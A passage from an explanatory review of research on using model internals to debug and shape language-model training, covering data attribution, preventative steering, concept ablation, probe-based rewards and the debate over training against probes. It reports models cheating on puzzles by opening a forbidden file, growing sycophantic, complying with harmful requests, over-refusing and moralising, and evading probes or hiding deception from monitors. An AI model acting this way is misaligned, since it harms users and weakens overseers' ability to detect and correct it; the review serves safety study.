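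These are high figures for a forecast that needs no training run, but the test was fairly easy. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, the prompts came from the training data, and the same SAE supplied both the forecast and the measurement. The result shows that average differences in the data carry over to the model's answers on similar prompts, but it is weak evidence about unrelated prompts, where emergent misalignment appears.

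It is also unclear how much the activations add beyond what one could learn by reading the text. Goodfire's announcement of the method, *Predictive Data Debugging*, argues that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what another model will learn from it, whereas activations allow a direct measurement, but it reports no test of this. For something like bold text, simply counting how often each kind of answer uses it could give a forecast.

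The method seems more useful for finding things that nobody would have thought to count. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model label the clusters, then read examples from the most suspicious ones. Some preference pairs taught the model to praise people who asked confused questions about physics. Others rewarded links to sensitive resources, and the trained model went on to produce its own links, most of which didn't exist. One group consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers contained the scene in detail, and the rejected ones were refusals. Ai2 (2026), which made the dataset, points out that researchers already knew to test for harmful requests but not for this.

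### A safety regression

The most serious discovery concerned harmful requests. In some pairs the preferred answer complied with one and the rejected answer refused, often because the request was framed as fiction. Training on such pairs should make a model comply more often, and it did in all four models tested. The three smaller ones used Dolci and the largest used a similar dataset, Tulu 3. These are the shares of harmful answers, averaged over several safety tests:

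| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Both fixes kept general accuracy within about one point of ordinary DPO. For the two small models, Bhalla and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one that did best on these same tests, which makes the fixes look somewhat better than they are. But they tried only one setting of each fix on the two large models, and the results were similar.

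Ordinary DPO also had a good effect that the fixes reduced or reversed. It raised Llama's compliance with harmless requests from 89% to 99%. With filtered data, compliance rose only to 96%, and with reward shaping it fell to 84%, leaving the model more cautious than before DPO.

The SAE helped find this problem but wasn't needed for the fixes. Bhalla and colleagues computed a single refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. They then removed the pairs in which the rejected answer scored highest on this direction relative to the preferred answer. The comparison leaves out two obvious baselines: removing 5% of pairs at random and removing pairs chosen by a classifier that reads the text.

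### Four ways to block a lesson

Bhalla and colleagues treat four existing techniques as versions of one idea. If something else already accounts for a concept in the preferred answers, training has less reason to build that concept into the model. Data filtering removes the pairs, or just the tokens, that carry the concept. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "use emoji liberally" during training and leaves it out afterwards, so that the model can attribute the emoji to the instruction. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training. Reward shaping changes the DPO loss to

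$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\Delta + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ measure how strongly the two answers express the concept.

A pair's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the $\sigma$ term, which is 0.5 for every pair at the start of ordinary DPO. Suppose the concept is refusal and $\lambda = -2$. If the preferred answer complies ($s^+ = -1$) and the rejected one refuses ($s^- = 1$), the added term is 4 and this factor drops to 0.018. If the preferred answer is the refusal, the added term is −4 and the factor rises to 0.982. The first pair then has almost no effect on training, and the second has nearly twice its usual effect. Filtering can remove pairs like the first but can't strengthen pairs like the second, which helps explain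 why reward shaping reduced harmful answers further.

Bhalla and colleagues tested all four techniques on a fault they had planted in the training data. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to mention goblins, and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the preferred answer mentioned them. After training, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of general test questions. All four techniques greatly reduced these mentions. Removing individual tokens worked for the goblin mentions, which depend on particular words, but was less reliable for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence.

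The paper's goblin test supports Goodfire's claim that its method can fix a fault, but not its claim that the method can find one. Bhalla and colleagues computed the goblin direction from separate examples they had generated for the purpose, so they already knew what to look for. A search for the word "goblin" would also have found the planted pairs.

In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues found real concepts harder to isolate than goblins. They tried to reduce one formatting style at a time (bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes), but most techniques reduced the other styles too, because the preferred answers tended to use several together. Using SAE features made the change more specific but removed less of the targeted style. One possible reason is that the SAE splits bold text into several features for different contexts, and the researchers used only one.

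### Faults that the method found but could not fix

For four of the behaviours that the prompt-based version had found, no technique came close to undoing the effect of DPO. Lower is better in every row:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark a question came from | 8% | 25% | 23% (reward shaping) |
| Fan fiction (average of seven ratings) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (keyword filter) |
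| Invented links in answers to 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 (text filter) |
| Praise for users in physics answers | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it undid about 15% of the increase. In two of the four cases, the best fix was a plain text filter that removed answers containing links or prompts containing certain words, without using the model's activations. For the benchmark names and the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues also tried removing the group of pairs that their method had flagged, but both behaviours ended up slightly more common than after ordinary DPO.

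Other pairs besides the flagged ones evidently taught these behaviours too. Bhalla and colleagues searched the SFT data and found a much larger group of the same fan fiction. The model had already learned the genre before DPO, so any pairs that rewarded similar stories could have strengthened it. Goodfire says finding better fixes for such narrow behaviours is among its most urgent tasks, and suggests rewriting the data instead of removing it.

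### Do value forecasts reflect anything besides refusal?

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied how the values that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expresses change during training. Values related to safety became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They then tried to predict the changes during DPO from the dataset alone. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the activation on the rejected answer from the activation on the preferred one, then took the dot product of the difference with a direction for each value. The forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the measured changes.

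However, most of the change in values came from the model refusing less often, and Sun and colleagues conclude that their method was probably just detecting this. Suppose the directions for caution, respect for the law and humour contain refusal with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If a dataset lowers refusal by 1 and teaches nothing else, the forecasts are −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1. The measured changes may well come out in the same order, because a test is likely to count many refusals as signs of caution and few as signs of humour. The method would then rank the three changes perfectly even though the dataset taught nothing specific about any of these values.

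To test whether activations are needed, the same study repeated the forecasts with text embeddings from a separate model. The embeddings did better than activations on SFT datasets and worse on DPO datasets. An exception was an SFT dataset of buggy code, which weakened some safety-related values. The activations predicted this weakening moderately well, and the embeddings did not. A text embedding captures that the examples are about programming, while the model's own activations may also reflect that something is wrong with the code.

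Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. For the 49 values with enough preference data, they trained separate copies of four base models on one value at a time. They then gave each copy dilemmas in which two values called for different actions, and measured how training on one value had affected the others. They scored an increase as the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed, so a model that sided with honesty in 60% of the dilemmas involving it before training on another value, and 70% afterwards, would score 0.25.

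To predict these scores without training on the values, Liu and colleagues compared the values' representations in the base model. One such representation was the persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait. The best method based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45, while using a text-embedding model to compare written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. The embedding model did much better with example answers than with descriptions, though still worse than the activation-based method. So part of that method's advantage came from having examples of the behaviour, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

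As with the side effects of steering, the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, so it can't capture effects that differ by direction. That limitation mattered little here, since a perfect symmetric measure would have reached 0.89. The gap between 0.45 and 0.89 must come mostly from information that the representations don't capture. The gap also suggests that much of the $R^2$ of 0.9 on Dolci came from measuring the same concepts that the pairs had directly rewarded.

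### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Tracing starts from a change that training has already caused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied one in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it complied if the request also set a 50-word limit. It also complied with other harmful requests that included instructions about the form of the answer, but still refused when those instructions were removed.

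Xiao and Aranguri ran answers from before and after DPO through the pre-DPO model, and subtracted the average activations of the earlier answers from those of the later ones to get a direction for the change in behaviour. For each training pair, they also subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the behaviour direction. For example, if the behaviour direction is $(2, 1)$, a pair with a difference of $(4, 2)$ has a similarity of 1, one with $(-2, -1)$ has −1, and one with $(1, -2)$ has 0. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request, while in the lowest-ranked pairs it refused.

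A ranking puts some pairs at the top even if they aren't causing the problem, so Xiao and Aranguri tested it by changing the data and repeating DPO. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78% but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The ranking also showed that a few of the 20 language models that wrote the answers accounted for a disproportionate share of the problem. Leaving out the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84%.

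For comparison, the researchers also ranked the pairs with a language-model judge, which scored how much more toxic the preferred answer was, and with a gradient method, which estimated how each pair would affect the behaviour. Both did better than the activation method when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the direction, for which the researchers had the language model Grok 4 generate 8,000 prompts and then sampled hundreds of answers to each. Building the direction also requires a model that has already gone through the harmful training, so this method can't predict the harm before the first run.

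In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked how much tracing can achieve when every example is harmful. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to other questions misaligned. They scored the examples with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how the behaviour would change if an example counted for more or less in training. Removing 20% of the examples at random hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

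WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, was less useful here. Removing the 20% of examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect. When Paulo and colleagues mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed misalignment about as much as filtering by influence. Text classifiers seem better at separating harmful examples from harmless ones than at ranking examples that are all harmful.

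Even an accurate ranking prevented little misalignment. A random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced as much misalignment as the full set, and removing the most influential fifth still leaves more than 4,700 examples. Influence also depends on the model. Rankings computed on one model helped filter data for others, but less than rankings computed on the model being fine-tuned.

### When removing the examples does not help

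Most behaviours that people want to remove from an assistant are less distinctive than bad advice. In 2026, another team studied such behaviours, including refusing requests, presenting both sides of a question, telling users that their feelings are valid, and using bold text. They retrained Olmo 3 many times on a small scale. Each run started from the 7-billion-parameter model just before SFT and trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the usual SFT data.

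Researchers scored every training example for each behaviour using influence functions, a probe, a comparison of activations, or a language-model judge. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model. For all four methods, the behaviour was generally about as common as when they removed the same number of examples at random, though refusal was the main exception.

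They first checked that the methods could work at all, using a dataset with a planted fault. It combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

| Ranking method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | none | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
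| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge, which only read the text, did as well as someone who knew which examples were risky, and better than the method that looked inside the model. This is unsurprising here, because any careful reader could see the faults in the financial advice. Xiao and Aranguri found the opposite with 30,000 pairs removed, but their judge rated only toxicity, and many of their pairs differed mainly in whether the model had agreed to write something crude.

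The failure on ordinary behaviours therefore probably has little to do with the quality of the rankings. When the team trained the model only on programming problems, many of the same behaviours appeared, although none of those problems are about users' feelings. Their best explanation is that the model had already learned to act as an assistant from conversations in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any SFT data brings this out. If so, removing a small set of examples would not prevent the behaviours. When they gave the model from before SFT the beginning of an assistant's answer and let it continue, it already showed most of them. Only refusal and the remarks about feelings seemed to be new, and filtering affected only refusal.

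Some of these results may be specific to the set-up, since the runs were small and the model had seen an unusual amount of assistant-like text before SFT. The result for bold text is also in doubt. Removing all the bold formatting from the training examples did not reduce the model's use of it, but a reader who tried to repeat the experiment found that removing it from the right examples did.

Most of the successes with DPO data involve refusal, which explains the safety regression on Dolci, the result on harmful requests with word limits, and most of the change in Olmo's values. In preference data, one answer often refuses while the other complies, so the pairs that teach refusal are easy to identify from either the text or the activations. Success with refusal is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work for flattery or invented links.

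Before building a filter, an engineer can check whether filtering could work by training briefly on a part of the data that has nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour appears anyway, removing examples is unlikely to prevent it, no matter how well the engineer ranks them.

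## Can internal readings be used to shape training as it runs?

If a developer can't separate the examples that teach an unwanted behaviour from the rest, they can keep all the data and change what the model learns from it. Researchers have tried adding an unwanted concept to the activations during training, removing it, and using probe scores as a reward. Developers also use the same directions and probes to detect bad behaviour, so some safety researchers think nobody should train on them.

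### Adding a trait so that the weights need not learn it

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues built steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. To get the vector for "evil", they prompted a model to answer questions as an evil character and then as a good one, and had a second model discard answers that didn't fit the assigned character. The vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector is taken from the layer where steering works best.

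Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vectors to screen training data, by measuring how much further along $v$ the training answers lie than the model's own answers to the same prompts. Screening only helps if the trait is visible in individual examples, and sometimes it isn't. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied the preference data for Olmo 3. Training on this data makes the model more likely to abandon its answer when a user objects, but a language-model judge flagged sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs. Removing the 30,000 pairs that scored highest on a sycophancy direction reduced the behaviour only slightly.

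Preventative steering, the other use of the vectors, doesn't require finding the examples. It replaces each activation $h$ at one layer with $h + \epsilon v$ while the model trains on the data, and drops the vector afterwards. Adding an evil vector during training can leave the model less evil than ordinary training would, because the weights don't have to supply the whole change themselves. Suppose a model has a value of 1 along $v$ and would fit some evil training data best with a value of 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply 5. If the vector supplies 3, the weights only have to go from 1 to 2, and the value is 2 once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 6, the total starts at 7, so training pushes the weights' contribution down to −1.

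In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on strongly evil answers, the model scored about 92 out of 100 for evil. Adding the vector at strengths of 1, 2 and 9 lowered the score to 63, 33 and 3, respectively. A random vector of the same length barely helped. Before training, the data pushed activations along the evil direction, and adding the vector reversed this push, as in the example. The method also lowered the evil score of models that were already evil, as expected from the example when the vector is large enough.

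The example also implies that subtracting the vector during training should make the result worse, because the weights then have to supply more of it. Drake and Eberstadt tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Steering away from a persona direction during full fine-tuning raised emergent misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it.

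This account does not fit every trait, however. On the same Qwen model, the hallucination vector reversed the push just as clearly, but the hallucination score fell only from 99 to 86.

### What preventative steering costs

A defence could also work by preventing the model from learning much at all. Grant and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still pick up. Without a defence, 99% of the text it wrote afterwards was in capitals. At strength 2 this fell to 51%, and strengths of 3 or more blocked both the evil behaviour and almost all of the capitals.

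General ability suffers less. Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, confirmed this on three models, whose MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength rose from 0 to 3. But even at full strength, steering only partly suppressed the traits, which still appeared in 28% to 95% of answers.

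Refusal rates changed much more than MMLU scores. When Tang and colleagues trained on hallucination data, adding the hallucination vector cut the success rate of one set of harmful requests from 61–91% to 4–22%, although at least 70% of answers still showed hallucination. Sycophancy vectors had smaller effects that varied between tests. In the largest model, compliance with another set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. These are single runs, but they show that a stable MMLU score doesn't rule out side effects on safety.

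Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that preventative steering worked very well against emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, but could stop a model from learning its task at all in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce good answers itself before it can learn from them, and a vector that pushes it towards evil behaviour may make this harder.

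The method that did best overall in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison mixes ordinary instruction data into the training set and doesn't use activations. It chooses answers on which deliberately misaligned models have a much higher loss than an aligned one. If the misaligned models average a loss of 3 on an answer and the aligned model has a loss of 2, the answer scores (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. The researchers then removed refusals from the top of the ranking, because too many of them made the model's answers less coherent.

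Inoculation prompting is an alternative that also reduces how much the weights need to change, but it uses a temporary instruction instead of a vector. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared it with preventative steering in nine set-ups, each with data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice. Neither method was better at both keeping the wanted trait and preventing the unwanted one. Preventative steering did have an advantage for traits that a prompt can't bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. In three set-ups of this kind, it succeeded in two, while prompting did poorly.

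A third method gave the best trade-offs. It trains a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait, attaches it frozen while the model learns the task, and then removes it. The results were too uncertain to say how much better this method is.

### Removing a concept while the model trains

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, does the reverse. Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in 2025. One first finds directions for the unwanted concept, for instance by interpreting the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, at right angles and of length 1, then each activation during training becomes

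$$h - VV^\top h.$$

If the activation is $h = (3, 2)$ and the concept is a single direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, the activation has a value of 3.4 along that direction. Ablating the direction leaves $(0.96, -0.72)$, which has a value of 0 along it. CAFT also removes this component from the error signal as it passes back through the network. Later layers can't use the concept to reduce the loss, so the loss creates no pressure to strengthen their response to it. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

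*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on the two models (24 and 32 billion parameters) its inventors tested. CAFT required a separate sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret the features, which is a lot of preparation for one fine-tuning run.

Any ablation restricts training a little, so a fair test also needs to ablate random directions for comparison. Drake and Eberstadt did this when they ablated a persona direction throughout training on insecure code. With LoRA, ablating the persona direction reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction reduced it only to 4.4%. The model still learned the coding task. With full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, ablating the persona direction reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, and ablating a random direction made no difference.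 The choice of direction matters, but about half of the misalignment under full fine-tuning must have come from something else.

Other researchers have had less success with CAFT. Riché and colleagues found that it gave a worse trade-off on average than either preventative steering or inoculation prompting. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues tried to use CAFT to remove the constant shift that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. They ablated five directions at the middle layer, but much of the shift remained in every model.

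Spurious cues provide a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows which concept the model shouldn't use. Fel and colleagues trained a vision transformer to tell landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 images in which every landbird stood on land and every waterbird on water. A model can score perfectly on these training images by using only the background. They then tested the model on all four combinations of bird and background and reported its accuracy on the worst one.

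With the pretrained network frozen and only a classifier trained on top, removing the background direction worked almost as well as training on balanced data. It also worked on chest X-rays. The task there was to recognise a collapsed lung, and every patient with one in the training set also had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. Ordinary training reached 33.3% on the worst group, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Removing the drain direction closed most of that gap.

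The result was worse when training could change the whole bird network. Removing the background direction at a middle layer worked less well than other methods Fel and colleagues tried, and information about the background was still available to later layers. Unlike a frozen network, a trainable one can learn to represent a removed concept differently.

### Intentional design

Goodfire had warned of this in February 2026 in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which set out a programme for deciding what a model learns from each example, instead of training it, testing it and adjusting the data afterwards. In its example, training on many texts that solve arithmetic problems in pirate speech teaches a model both to calculate and to talk like a pirate.

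To separate the arithmetic in a text from its pirate speech, one can measure how much training on the text would change each feature of a sparse autoencoder. At every token, one multiplies the feature's activation by the inner product of its direction and the gradient, then averages over the text. If the pirate-speech feature has an activation of 2 and an inner product of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 at that token. Because the features have plain-language labels, a person, or a model following written principles, could keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech.

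The obvious way to reject the pirate concept is to project its direction out of the gradient. Goodfire warns that this will eventually fail if fitting the data requires the concept, because the model will learn another way to express it. For example, when Grant and colleagues removed the evil direction from the gradient at every layer, the model still reached an evil score of 89.6, compared with 90.0 without intervention. Forcing the gradient to push against evil gave a score of 0.5, but doing so for more than one pass through the data made the model incoherent.

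Goodfire instead proposes working with the optimiser by removing the training pressure to learn the concept. Preventative steering fits this description. CAFT fits it less well because it also projects out a direction, although Goodfire lists it among the methods that inspired the programme.

Fel and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, proposed a penalty on how much the model's answer depends on a concept. Let $s$ be the score for an answer, $z$ the activation and $v$ the concept's direction. One version adds

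$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\big((\nabla s \cdot v)(z \cdot v)\big)^2\right]$$

to the loss. Suppose $s = 2z_1 + z_2$, the background is $z_1$, and $z = (3, 1)$. The background contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the score, so the penalty is $36\lambda$. If training lowers the weight on $z_1$ from 2 to 0, the penalty disappears even though $z_1$ is still 3. The model can go on representing the background as long as its answer doesn't depend on it.

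On the birds, penalties of this kind at the last layer raised the worst group's accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. Fel and colleagues recomputed the background direction every 100 steps, because a penalty on the original direction became less effective as the network changed. They found the direction by comparing 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Anyone who has such pairs could also label the birds and add them to the training data, which is a simple baseline that the penalty needs to beat.

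The sycophancy experiment is stronger evidence, because filtering had failed there. With the penalty, Olmo 3 kept nearly all of the benchmark gains from preference training, and its sycophancy did not rise. Fel and colleagues compared this with lowering the learning rate, which reduces both the gains and the sycophancy. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and changes to the reward did no better than the lower learning rate. Preventative steering did better, though not as well as the penalty. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

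### Features as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and scoring factual accuracy well takes a lot of work because a person, or a language model with web search, has to check every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, asked whether a probe could do the checking, on the theory that a model's activations often reflect uncertainty that its text doesn't express.

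Prasad and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labelled the claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes on a frozen copy of Gemma to reproduce the labels. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model being trained gets a separate prompt in which it can maintain, retract or correct the claim.

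Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is a product of three scores,

$$\text{reward} = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times \text{probe score},$$

with the original Gemma judging the first two from the text. An off-topic reply with a relevance of 0 earns nothing, however high the probe rates it. The reward probes read the frozen copy's activations, so training can't raise the reward by changing the activations they read. It can only change what the model writes.

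After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from retractions and corrections that resolved a false claim. The remaining 35 came from inserting these retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also generated 32 replies for each suspect claim and used the probes to pick one.

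Much of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes after training too. Without the training, Gemma already had about 31% fewer hallucinations when it was given the same alarms and its own corrections were inserted. The full system caught only 56% of the false claims and dealt properly with 58% of those.

The clearest advantage is cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written judgements at choosing among 256 finished replies, by nearly 15 percentage points, but that doesn't show how well a cheap text-based judge would work as the reward in training.

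The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't just become more cautious. It lost 2 points on MMLU and stayed within about 1 point of its earlier scores on nine other benchmarks. Gemini labelled the training data and graded the results, which could favour the system, though the researchers checked samples by hand.

### The case against training on internal signals

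If a developer trains a model until a deception probe stops raising alarms, the model may have become honest, or it may still deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect. The developer can no longer use the probe to tell which. Zvi Mowshowitz made this argument in his 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Some researchers had also hoped to use interpretability as a final check on finished models, but that check is less informative if the model was trained against the same tools.

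*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) used probes for harmful content as the only signal for making two models safer, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When the probes stayed fixed, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers.

Updating the probes after every training step made harmful answers much rarer. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes trained on the finished models detected harmfulness and honesty about as well as probes on the original models had. Training with probes beat DPO when examples were scarce, but DPO caught up at 5,000 pairs.

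A probe gives no information about what a good answer looks like, and some of the safer answers were odd. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Others produced garbled text.

The way a probe's score enters training also matters. If the error signal passes through the probe, training can lower the score by changing the activations directly. If the score is only a reward, training makes low-scoring text more likely and has no such direct route. Fel and colleagues compared the two on harmful answers and on a number puzzle in which the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. They then measured how well the *original* probe still worked:

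| Behaviour | Before training | Error signal through the probe | Score as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

For both measures, 0.5 is chance. New linear probes recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the model.

Both approaches almost eliminated the cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100%. With the probe score, almost no attempts opened it, and the models solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Hardly any of the models cheated on chess puzzles, which they had never trained on. Discarding the attempts that cheated worked in only one of three runs. However, opening a file is easy to see in a transcript, and the baselines didn't include subtracting points for it.

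In the experiments on harmful answers, models trained with the reward refused more safe requests (14 to 20%) than those trained through the probe (2 to 10%). After much longer training, their answers turned into repeated refusals or long moralising passages, which the probe still scored as harmless.

Earlier evidence also suggests that the training method affects how well a probe keeps working. Wehner and Fritz, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), found that their probe stayed useful after preference training but lost some accuracy under supervised fine-tuning. They couldn't tell whether preference training had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic output. In a test with one seed, Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy.

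These results counter the strong form of the objection, that training on an internal signal always destroys it. But a developer who uses a probe to monitor a deployed model would have to retrain the probe after each round of such training, which requires labelled examples of the behaviour. These are easy to get for harmful answers, but may not be for deception that a model has learned to hide.

The tests also used modest amounts of training, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues report that longer training can weaken the original probe even when the reward comes from a frozen copy, and they consider it an open question whether the results hold for the largest models. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Goodfire, whose business depends on methods like these.

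Neel Nanda, who led the study of grokking in modular addition, defended the research in February in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He doesn't know whether using these methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and thinks that is a reason to find out. He sees little immediate risk because the methods would be very awkward to fit into how laboratories now train such models. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection for straightforward language-model training but still supports the wider research, partly because the human brain seems to reward itself according to its own beliefs, such as the belief that a distant friend is happy.

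Goodfire proposes using faster tools, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, to guide training, and reserving slower ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, to examine the result. Like a held-out test set, the reserved tools are a weaker check if they are too similar to those used in training. Goodfire acknowledges that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a change to the model that makes one fail could make others fail too.
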